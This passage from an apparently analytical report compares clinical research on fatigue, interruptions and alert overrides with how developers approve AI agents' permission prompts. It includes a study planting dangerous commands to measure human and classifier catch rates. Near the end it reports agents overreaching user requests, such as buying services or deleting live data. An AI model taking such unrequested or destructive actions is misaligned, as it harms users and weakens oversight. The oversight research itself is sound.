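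The physicians judged 89% of the ECGs correctly when the ECGs interrupted the video, and 91% when they read a similar set afterwards without interruptions or a time limit. They caught 82% of the heart attacks in the interrupted session and 81% in the uninterrupted one. But on the ECGs they felt unsure about, they were less accurate when interrupted.

These results are reassuring, but the studies could have missed an effect large enough to matter to a developer. Soares and colleagues planned their study to detect a drop of 10 percentage points, and the third Saudi experiment had only 15 people in each group. If a reviewer's detection rate for dangerous commands fell by even five percentage points, the missed commands could do considerable damage. In addition, 5 of every 13 ECGs in the simulation showed a heart attack. People who expect trouble that often are unlikely to stop looking for it,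 whereas dangerous commands are rare among the harmless ones an agent proposes.

The disagreement with the Sydney study may arise partly from differences in what people had to remember. Westbrook and colleagues cite a simulation in which every anaesthetist who responded immediately to an interruption then gave a blood transfusion without checking the blood product, a step they forgot because nothing prompted them to do it. In the Saudi experiments, by contrast, the computer returned participants to the unfinished case and prompted them for a diagnosis. An approval prompt similarly stays on the screen until the developer answers it. But nothing reminds a developer to finish reading a log or to check which database the agent is using, so interruptions are probably more dangerous during those tasks.

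Direct evidence from real emergency departments is scarce. Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, reviewed 19 studies and found only one that directly examined task errors. They conclude that the research does not establish that distractions harm patients.

### Shorter shifts for trainee doctors

Researchers can vary how much doctors sleep by changing their shifts. In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004) did this in two intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Interns (doctors in their first year of training) worked a traditional schedule in one unit and a shorter one in the other, assigned at random. The traditional schedule included up to 34 hours of continuous work, while the shorter one limited it to about 16 and gave interns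 nearly an hour more sleep a day.

Observers followed the interns day and night, and the study covered 2,203 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day). The interns made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule, with its long shifts, which was 36% more than the 100 they made on the shorter schedule. The difference was largest for serious diagnostic errors, with 18.6 per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 3.3 on the shorter one, although this comparison is based on only 27 errors.

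In this trial, a "serious" error was one that harmed the patient or could easily have done so. Colleagues caught about half of these errors in time. Preventable injuries involving interns were also more common on the long shifts, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. The observers knew which schedule each intern was working, but the physicians who classified the errors did not. The hospital used four interns instead of three on the shorter schedule, so that cutting each intern's hours would not increase their number of patients.

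ROSTERS, a larger trial led by the same researcher, got the opposite result. It covered 38,821 patient-days in six children's intensive care units across the United States (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*). Each unit collected data for eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and for eight months on one with a 16-hour limit, in random order.

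On the shorter schedule, the trainees slept almost four hours more per week and did better on tests of alertness. But they made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 79.0 on the longer schedule. After adjustment for differences between the units and periods, the error rate was 53% higher. The trainees also had more patients on the shorter schedule, an average of 8.8 each, up from 6.7.

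### Whether ROSTERS proves that workload was to blame

Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* attributes the error rates to the extra patients. Charles Czeisler, one of the investigators, says in it that before the trial some units had four or five patients per trainee and others had ten. He says that adding a quarter more to the busiest units brought them to "a breaking point".

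Differences between the units support this explanation. Error rates rose on the shorter schedule in the three units that started with the most patients per trainee. In the unit that started with the fewest, the error rate fell to about a quarter of its previous level. The explanation also fits the 2004 trial, in which the extra intern kept workload constant and errors fell.

The statistical support is much weaker. Landrigan and colleagues recalculated the ROSTERS result to allow for the number of patients per trainee, and the result depended on how they entered that number in the model. As a continuous quantity, it made the shorter schedule appear to cut errors almost in half (a relative risk of 0.54). When they sorted it into four bands, the relative risk was 0.74. With three bands it was 1.32, so the shorter schedule still went with about a third more errors. The researchers call these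 findings exploratory. The French staffing recommendations in *Formal guidelines from an expert panel* state only that the difference disappeared after adjustment, which leaves out how unstable the estimates were.

Other staff had a higher recorded error rate on the shorter schedule, which further complicates the comparison. Subtracting the trainees' errors from each unit's total leaves about 84 per 1,000 patient-days on the shorter schedule and 53 on the longer one. Overloaded trainees might have caused this by leaving more work to their colleagues. But the people collecting the data knew which schedule was in force and may have recorded errors more readily on one of them. In the 2004 trial, errors that did not involve interns hardly changed.

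ROSTERS therefore shows that errors can rise under a schedule with more sleep when each doctor also has more patients. It does not prove that the extra patients caused the errors, because the trial randomised schedules, not patient numbers, and included only six units. More frequent handovers between shifts are a possible but less likely cause, since handovers increased in all six units and only three got worse.

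Other trials are inconclusive. One, described in the French recommendations, compared shifts of 12, 16 and 24 hours in intensive care and found no difference in adverse events. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, a systematic review, reports mixed results for sleepiness, attention and fatigue. One trial in the review found that emergency physicians' thinking was impaired after a 24-hour shift but not after a 14-hour night shift.

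Few people who review AI actions work 24 hours at a stretch, although an on-call engineer may approve an agent's repair at three in the morning after little sleep. The staffing lesson applies more widely. If a company shortens its reviewers' shifts without hiring more reviewers, each will have to make more decisions per hour, which may cancel out the benefit of better rest.

### The dispute over decision fatigue

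Decision fatigue is the idea that people put less effort into each decision as they make more of them. The supposed cause is the deciding itself. If the effect is real and strong, a developer's eightieth approval of the day will be worse than the first, even if the developer slept well and has worked for only a few hours.

In the best-known study, Israeli judges were much more likely to grant parole to prisoners whose cases they heard early in the day or just after a meal. Critics argued that the study overestimated the effect. Researchers have since reported similar patterns in medicine, such as doctors prescribing more antibiotics and opioids, and referring fewer patients for surgery, later in the day.

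*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) collected 82 publications, 72 of them quantitative. About 45% of the quantitative tests found a significant effect. That is far more than chance would produce, but it doesn't show that decision fatigue occurs in 45% of situations. A trivial difference can be statistically significant in a very large set of records, and a significant difference may have nothing to do with fatigue. Maier and colleagues also criticise the field for defining decision fatigue inconsistently and measuring it poorly.

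Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026) used the usual method in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, analysing two million visits to Israeli military clinics by hour of the day. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits at eight in the morning and 8.0% at four in the afternoon. Referrals to emergency departments rose from 2.3% to 3.0%, with a dip after lunch. The researchers had chosen to study antibiotic prescriptions and spinal X-rays because earlier work suggested that fatigue affects them, but neither showed a consistent trend.

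The researchers attribute the changes to decision fatigue. But soldiers who wake up ill may go to the clinic first thing in the morning, so afternoon patients may need less sick leave. The records alone are not enough to separate this effect from that of doctors' fatigue.

The theory can also explain almost any result afterwards. Gutman and colleagues interpret fewer sick notes as a sign of fatigue because refusing leave suits the army and spares the doctor a difficult judgement. If sick notes had increased, someone could have said that tired doctors sign them to avoid an argument.

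### The test on Swedish triage nurses

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tried to fix both problems in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They used records of 231,076 calls to a Swedish telephone service, in which 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed care on a five-step scale. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the researchers saw the data, so they could not choose a definition of fatigue to suit the results.

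They predicted that tired nurses would more often give their usual rating for a given type of complaint. They also predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings on average, because sending a caller to a doctor is safer and easier than asking more questions.

The main comparison used the hours between one and five in the afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for about half an hour and taken four. Both groups answered calls from the same queue, and the system assigned callers to them almost at random. The same nurses rotated between the two shifts. A difference in ratings between the groups would therefore be hard to attribute to the callers, the time of day or the type of nurse. This makes the comparison a quasi-experiment,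 in which ordinary scheduling approximated random assignment.

The second comparison used runs of at least five calls immediately before and after a break. These calls were close together in time, so the mix of callers was unlikely to change much.

Neither comparison showed a meaningful effect. During the overlap, the odds of a nurse giving their usual rating were 7% higher on the morning shift, with an interval from 6% lower to 20% higher. Average urgency was 0.07 of a step higher, equivalent to the tired nurses rating one call in fourteen a step higher. Around breaks, both differences went in the opposite direction to the one predicted, and nurses were slightly less likely to give their usual rating before the break than after it.

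The same records also show that time of day can be a misleading measure of fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. Different people call at night, partly because ordinary clinics are closed, so these figures alone can't establish that nurses become more cautious as they tire. Counting a nurse's calls since the start of the shift does not solve the problem, because later calls also come later in the day.

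### How much the Swedish result settles

Andersson and colleagues report that their data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, depends on which effect sizes the researchers considered plausible beforehand. They allowed for differences of ten points or more on a scale from 0 to 4, which counts heavily against any small effect and so exaggerates the strength of the result. A conventional one-sided test of the urgency difference during the overlap would give a p-value of about 0.03, which many researchers would call significant evidence for decision fatigue.

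The estimates themselves are more informative because they rule out a large effect on these ratings, though not a very small one. This casts doubt on claims that decisions deteriorate badly within a few hours.

The study has other limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. They did not measure how tired the nurses felt, and they inferred breaks from gaps between calls. The nurses also used software that guided them through each caller's symptoms, which may have protected their decisions from fatigue. More importantly for oversight, the study measured whether ratings shifted, not whether they were correct. If tired nurses had rated some callers too high and others too low, the average could have stayed the same.

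This result also directly conflicts with earlier work by Allan and colleagues, who found that nurses on a medical helpline gave more cautious advice the longer they had gone without a break. Allan also co-authored the review by Maier and colleagues. The nurses' jobs in the two studies are very similar, so the difference may come from the methods or from something about the two services. Andersson and colleagues have the stronger design, because they fixed their analysis in advance and compared nurses who were taking the same calls. But they studied only one service, so their result can't settle the question for every kind of decision.

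The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Maier and colleagues found mixed results and a poorly defined concept, while Andersson and colleagues accept that a weaker effect may exist in particular settings. A developer should not assume that judgement fails after a fixed number of decisions, or cite the Swedish study as proof that reviewers can approve prompts all day without getting worse.

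Approving prompts also differs from triage in ways that could make the decline steeper. The nurses took about 21 calls in a typical shift, with a median length of six and a half minutes, and had to talk to every caller however tired they were. A developer may face far more prompts and can answer each without reading it. If approvals become more careless over a session, the cause may be alert fatigue rather than the effort of deciding.

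### Which conditions to model

None of these studies involved people reviewing an AI system's actions, so the last column of the table is a judgement. Interruptions, short sleep and heavy caseloads are worth including in the analysis despite their uncertain effects, because they are common and a company can change them.

| Condition | Strength of evidence | Size of effect | Transfer to reviewing AI actions |
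|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | Mixed: a small observational study found more errors, while experiments found no significant loss of accuracy | 2.8 times as many clinical prescribing errors in Westbrook and colleagues; 2 percentage points lower ECG accuracy in Soares and colleagues, within chance | Fairly good for prompts that break into other work; interruptions are probably worse where the operator must remember to check something |
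| Multitasking | Weak: one observational study | 1.9 times as many procedural errors | Plausible for a developer supervising several agents |
| Short sleep and very long shifts | Moderate, but the trials disagree | 36% more serious errors with long shifts in the 2004 trial; ROSTERS found the reverse when caseloads also rose | Good for night and on-call work, limited for an ordinary working day |
| Heavy caseload | Suggestive: no trial varied caseload alone | 53% more serious errors in ROSTERS as patients per trainee rose from 6.7 to 8.8, cause unproven | Plausible wherever a company sets the number of decisions per reviewer |
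| Many decisions within a normal shift | Good evidence against a large effect in telephone triage; mixed elsewhere | About 0.07 of a step on a five-step urgency scale | Uncertain, because prompts are quicker, more numerous and easier to skip than calls |

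## Learning from clinical alerts and workarounds

Hospital software shows doctors and nurses thousands of warnings a year, and they dismiss most of them. These alerts are the closest clinical parallel to approval prompts. In both cases, the easiest response lets the work continue as planned, whether that means overriding a clinical alert or approving an agent's prompt.

### Cognitive overload and desensitization

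There are two main explanations of alert fatigue. One, cognitive overload, is that clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort, so they can't pick out the alerts that matter. If so, we would expect them to respond to fewer alerts when they get more per patient, when patients are more complicated, or when more of the alerts are useless. Removing useless alerts should help.

According to the desensitization account, people get used to an alert by seeing it repeatedly. If so, an alert should work best when new and lose its effect over the following months, even on people who are not busy. The remedy would be to retire old alerts or change how they look.

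Desensitization and overload could both explain alert fatigue, and earlier research offered some support for each. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a study in which the response rate to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, as desensitization predicts. In another, the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86% after their hospital withdrew irrelevant alerts, which fits overload. But a systematic review had found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

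### A test on 1.6 million alerts

Ancker and colleagues tested both accounts using the records of 112 primary care clinicians at health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

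Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, meaning reminders they had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. Clinicians also tended to accept fewer drug alerts when more of them were repeats, but they accepted so few overall that this result was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors.

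The amount of work, measured by patients and visits per year, made no difference. To test desensitization, the researchers followed six newly launched reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. This was probably because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season.

Limited time may explain the 30% drop in acceptance more simply than fatigue from extra reminders. At the median of 3.2 reminders per visit and 19% acceptance, a clinician acts on roughly 62 reminders per 100 visits. With one more reminder per visit and acceptance 30% lower, the clinician acts on about 57. This rough calculation suggests that clinicians have time to act on a limited number of reminders and that extra ones mostly go unanswered.

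### Limits of comparing clinicians' averages

Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians' average acceptance rates. They did not vary the number of reminders or follow one person's responses through a day, so the study can't show that adding a reminder makes a doctor ignore the others. Clinicians who receive many reminders may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The researchers adjusted for how many illnesses patients had, but they had no data on interruptions or time pressure.

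Cause and effect could also run the other way. If a doctor dismisses a vaccination reminder, it will probably reappear at the patient's next visit. Clinicians who dismiss more reminders would then see more reminders in total and more repeats, even if repetition did not affect their behaviour.

The finding about workload is weaker than it looks, because visits per year partly measure whether someone works full-time, and even a part-time doctor can have a frantic afternoon. The test of desensitization is also limited. It covered only six reminders, and the clinicians already received thousands of alerts a year, so they may have stopped paying attention to alerts in general before the new ones arrived. The overload and desensitization accounts also overlap on repeated alerts. Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as useless information that adds to overload, but each repeat is also another exposure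 to the same alert, which is why people stop responding according to the desensitization account.

On either account, the results give designers a reason to remove repeated alerts that add no new information, but they do not show how much this would improve attention.

### What a high override rate can and cannot prove

Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026) report in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* that override rates for drug-interaction alerts consistently exceed 90%. They conclude that rates this high make alerts nearly futile, but that doesn't follow from the rate alone.

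Suppose a system produces 1,000 alerts and only 50 call for a change to the prescription. A careful doctor who judges every alert correctly will override the other 950, or 95%. A careless doctor who accepts 50 alerts at random will have the same override rate but can expect to catch only two or three of the 50 real problems. Reviewers can tell the two doctors apart only by checking their individual decisions.

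Many overrides are correct. A doctor may know something that the record doesn't contain, or the patient may have taken both drugs together for years without trouble. Ancker and colleagues did not know how serious each drug alert was and did not review whether each override was appropriate, so they could not say whether fewer overrides would make patients safer. They also found that nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts. This might reflect greater care, but the researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may also rely more on the alerts because they have less training in pharmacology.

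In one study they cite, expert reviewers judged which overrides of drug-interaction alerts were inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. This is better evidence than any override rate that clutter leads to bad decisions, because the reviewers assessed the decisions themselves.

### What makes staff dismiss or silence alerts

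Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors objected to alerts that were irrelevant, repetitive or badly timed, or that came several at once. They rarely blamed the number of alerts alone. An example of bad timing is an alert that appears when a doctor opens a patient's chart and interrupts the task the doctor opened it for.

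Doctors dismissed alerts for several reasons that had little to do with the alerts' content. Some clicked through warnings about a drug because a senior colleague had told them to prescribe it. Others gave low priority to alerts that went to a whole team: "if it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job". New doctors also learned to dismiss alerts by watching their colleagues do it. One interviewee reasoned that a truly important alert would not have a "not now" button.

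The doctors reported more alert fatigue late at night, at the end of a shift and during busy ward rounds. They also reported more at the very start of a shift, when they did not yet know enough about their patients to respond properly. A developer who returns to an agent after lunch and finds six prompts waiting may also know too little about the work to respond properly.

Some of the people Newton and colleagues interviewed said they had become desensitized to alerts, which Ancker and colleagues' data did not show. One said that an alert's colour stops mattering once the same alert has appeared 20 times in a day. The two studies may not conflict, because an alert can lose its effect within a day without a steady decline over months. But interviews reveal what people notice about themselves, and Newton and colleagues did not check the accounts against system logs.

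The interviews also show why speed is a poor measure of attention. Some doctors could recognise a familiar alert at a glance and found it useful even though they dismissed it immediately. A long pause could mean careful thought or a confusing message. Newton and colleagues therefore recommend asking clinicians about their experience as well as measuring override rates and response times.

People's reports can be misleading too. *Workload and workflow implications associated with the use of electronic clinical decision support tools* (Fletcher, Burns and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 87 studies from general practice and primary care. In one study, about half of the staff surveyed said that a decision-support system slowed their clinic down, although informal timing at one clinic found no significant delay. A designer should take such a complaint seriously, since people may avoid a tool that feels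 slow, but should measure the delay before trying to fix it.

### Workarounds in barcode medication systems

Staff sometimes bypass a whole safety step instead of just dismissing a warning. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examined how nurses did this at five US hospitals. Before giving a drug, a nurse was supposed to scan the barcodes on the package and the patient's wristband, and the computer would warn of a mismatch. The researchers watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, attended meetings and analysed a month of override records.

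The researchers found 15 kinds of workaround. In seven, nurses or doctors left out a step, such as scanning the patient's wristband. In one, nurses recorded a drug as given before the patient had taken it. The other seven involved unauthorised steps, such as scanning a copy of the wristband taped to a doorframe or worn on the nurse's belt.

Koppel and colleagues identified 31 probable causes of the workarounds, including dead batteries, weak wireless signals, carts too big for patients' rooms, wristbands that patients had chewed, and too few staff. Some barcodes were unreadable because another label, sometimes a reminder to scan the barcode, covered them. None of the workarounds was malicious, and some were reasonable, such as not waking a patient to scan a wristband.

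Nurses overrode the barcode system for 10.3% of the drugs they recorded and 4.2% of patient identifications. These figures do not measure how common workarounds were, and they could leave out some of the worst ones, because scanning a copy of the patient's barcode on the doorframe produces what looks like a proper scan. The reasons nurses entered also had limited value, because for more than three quarters of the drug overrides with a usable reason, they reported only that the barcode would not scan.

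The study did not measure how often workarounds harmed patients, but it did find evidence that the system worked. In one year at four of the hospitals, 23,828 mismatch warnings apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient instead of overriding the warning. Staff can therefore benefit from a safety system that they regularly work around, so a company should not respond to workarounds by simply removing the check.

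The technology has improved since the researchers collected their data in 2003–2006. But *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review of qualitative studies, still lists unusable barcodes, poor connections, interruptions and a bad fit with clinical work among the problems.

Several of the hospital workarounds have plausible counterparts in work with AI agents:

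| Workaround in Koppel and colleagues | Reason or circumstance | Possible counterpart with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a spare copy of the wristband | Saves time and effort | Running a script that answers every prompt with "approve" |
| Muting the scanner's alarms | The sound might disturb patients | Turning off notifications during meetings |
| Scanning one package several times for a dose made up of several packages | The packages look identical | Approving a batch after reading only the first command |
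| Recording a drug as given in advance | The system requests the record before the patient has taken the drug | Marking a change as reviewed so that the agent can continue |

### The Vanderbilt medication death

On 26 December 2017 a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville was waiting for a scan and asked for something to calm her claustrophobia. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, gives the times in its *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018). A doctor's order for Versed, a sedative, entered the system at 2:47 pm, and the pharmacy verified it two minutes later. At 2:59 a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, took vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles needed for breathing, from an electronic medicine cabinet. The patient died after receiving it.

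According to Michigan Public (2022), the nurse first typed "VE" into the cabinet's search box and did not find Versed. She then used an override that unlocked a much larger range of drugs and typed "VE" again, and the cabinet offered vecuronium. Versed had been available all along under its generic name, midazolam (University of Florida, 2022), so the nurse did not need the override, but she did not know that.

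She then missed several chances to notice the mistake. The override screen had a red warning that overrides were for urgent orders. The vial's cap was labeled "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". She told investigators that she read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but did not recheck the name. According to UNT Health Science Center, she was talking with a colleague she was mentoring while she searched. She looked for a barcode scanner in Radiology, but the hospital's later action plan listed scanning there as still "pending". She also left the patient unmonitored, and CMS found that the hospital's policies gave no guidance on monitoring patients after high-risk drugs.

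It is unclear how routine such overrides were at Vanderbilt. The hospital's medication safety officer testified that technical problems with its cabinets in 2017 had ended weeks before the death. ECRI's *avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors* notes that the CMS report omits how many overrides nurses made each day to keep up with their work. If nurses routinely overrode the cabinets, this override looks less like a reckless exception. A 2025 review, *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing cabinet for medicines*, cites frequent non-urgent overrides as a known danger of these cabinets, but it does not show what was normal on this ward.

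Authorities took different views of who was responsible. Tennessee's health department decided in October 2018 not to discipline the nurse, according to a timeline from UTCLE, a legal education provider. CMS inspected the hospital soon afterwards and found that the nurse had not followed the procedures for giving medication, but also that the hospital had not thoroughly analysed the causes of the death or done enough to prevent another. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that prosecutors called the override reckless, while an investigator testified that the hospital bore "heavy" responsibility. In March 2022 a jury convicted the nurse of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult but acquitted her of reckless homicide, according to Patient Safety Solutions.

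The nurse's failure to check the drug's name does not excuse the design, because the red warning and the label on the vial both relied on the same distracted person to stop and read them. Since a better interface could have prevented the mix-up, the override doesn't count as abnormal use. There is still a reasonable case for holding the nurse responsible, because checking a drug's name is a basic part of the job and she had several opportunities to do it.

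The hospital's changes support this view. In March 2018 it removed vecuronium from the drugs available by override. After the CMS inspection, it changed the search so that staff had to type "PARA", for "paralyzing agent", to find such drugs. It kept a similar drug, rocuronium, available by override because a delay in an emergency could also harm patients. The 2025 review of cabinets mentions a proposal to require five letters in a search, though three would have been enough in this case to separate "VER" from "VEC".

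### Counting prompts and studying shortcuts

A company that makes or uses an AI agent should count approval prompts per task as well as per day. An operator may be able to handle forty prompts spread over forty small jobs, but probably not forty during one database repair. Ancker and colleagues provide only indirect support for this, having found that reminders per visit, but not visits per year, predicted how clinicians responded.

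The company should also measure what share of prompts are repeats. A prompt could reasonably count as a repeat if the same operator has already approved the same command on the same target. The same command on a live database instead of a test one would not count. In Ancker and colleagues' data on repeated drug alerts, clinicians who overrode the first alert overrode 99.9% of the later ones. If operators also approve nearly all of an agent's repeated prompts, many of those prompts are candidates for removal, but the company needs to check first that the actions were safe.

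Shortcuts deserve similar study. A company can record when operators create broad "always allow" rules, switch off checks or approve several prompts within a second. The log will miss some shortcuts, just as a hospital's records miss the wristband on the doorframe, so someone also needs to watch operators work and ask why they take shortcuts, without threatening to punish them for the answer. Koppel and colleagues recommend making the approved procedure easier than the workaround wherever possible, and coaching staff instead of punishing them.

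The events just before a shortcut are particularly useful for understanding why someone took it. At Vanderbilt, a failed search was followed by an override and the same search again, which points to a problem with drug names. If developers often grant an agent full access right after it fails to read one folder, they probably can't find a way to grant access to that folder alone.

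## Measuring how people approve AI actions in practice

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work.

Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an "always allow" rule for some shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic adds that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow anything that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter rule is nearly as broad, because a Python script can delete files or upload data just as a shell command can. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so either nearly half or about a quarter of active users have a very broad rule.

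A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks switched off. 62% of users have worked this way or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

These choices make the 97% figure harder to interpret, because it leaves out actions that people have told the agent to stop asking about. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

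### What a 97% approval rate can tell a developer

Like the override rate for clinical alerts, the approval rate doesn't show by itself how careful people are. Let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate (the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops), and *f* the share of harmless prompts that the reviewer rejects anyway. Then:

rejection rate = *d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *f*

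Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts, but Anthropic does not report what share of prompts are dangerous. If one prompt in ten were dangerous, users could be catching at most 30% of the dangerous ones, even if every prompt they rejected were dangerous. If one in a thousand were dangerous, catching all of them instead of none would change the rejection rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the rate would be almost useless for estimating how many users catch.

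The figure for plans shows that users do not accept everything the agent proposes. It doesn't show that they read plans more carefully than commands, because people can reject a safe plan that isn't what they wanted. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they intervene in an agent's work. The most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. A plan is a natural place to notice a misunderstanding, so we would expect more rejections there even from people who read plans and commands equally carefully.

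To measure the catch rate directly, researchers have to know which prompts are dangerous. The simplest way is to plant some.

### The study of 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic measured how people approve AI actions in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

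The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these totals:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
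| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The paired result is more informative than the two percentages because it shows how little the testers would have added to the classifier. Together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If testers had caught the classifier's 116 misses at the same rate as dangerous commands overall, they would have stopped about 16 of them, but they stopped only 6. Commands that get past the classifier may be harder for people to recognise as dangerous too, so a company can't assume that human and automated reviewers fail independently.

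The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. The testers' decline was far steeper than any in the records of the Swedish triage nurses.

However, Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who encountered the command late may have differed from those who encountered it early. For example, a tester who clicks through everything reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner and might have missed the command at any point. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers were in each group. If 100 testers encountered the command after 50 prompts, 5% would be five people, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

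Even with a random position, the study could not separate tiredness from alert fatigue, because testers who had answered more prompts had usually also worked longer and may have been keener to finish.

### Whether working developers would do better

Testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. Wiping a database in a test environment may destroy nothing of value, and some testers may have approved such a command for that reason. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. It is also unclear how much they knew about software, because Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its article and "paid developers" in its chart caption.

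Unlike these commands, real ones are often not clearly dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a routine-looking setup script, where approval authorises whatever code the script contains. Its analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of these and uninformative prompts in 31, with some overlap. Reports of damage can't show how often review works, but they show that some prompts don't give even an attentive reader the information needed to refuse.

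Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the study to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The company's account does not list the commands, and if they were obviously dangerous, they may have been easier for the classifier to catch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. That test used an earlier version of the classifier and only 52 cases, but it suggests that 89% is not a safe estimate for every kind of danger.

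The August study also reports no false-alarm rate, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The earlier test is reassuring on this point, because the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. In the same post, the company says that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression".

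None of these limits is likely to reverse the comparison, since testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the classifier. But the 13.6% figure could be very different in other settings. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people with no software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

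Several differences could explain the higher rate. Yan described each action in plain language, participants had no task other than supervising the agent, and the study took about 11 minutes. Problems were also common, as in the ECG simulation, with more than a third of the actions deserving a refusal. The actions were also milder than a destructive command, and some approvals may have been deliberate. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

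Results from another of Yan's groups suggest that fewer prompts don't always lead to better decisions. A model approved eight harmless actions itself and left the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the 44 participants. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no more than the people who saw all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to cause alert fatigue, so the result is weak evidence about a developer who sees two hundred a day. But it suggests that removing harmless prompts won't help people who don't recognise overreach or don't mind it.

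### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and a model graded each one on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The severity scale ran from 0 to 10, with 7 standing for damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

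Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained harm of at least level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested. The gap appeared at every severity level. This evidence avoids the main weakness of the tester study because these people were doing their own work and the damage was real.

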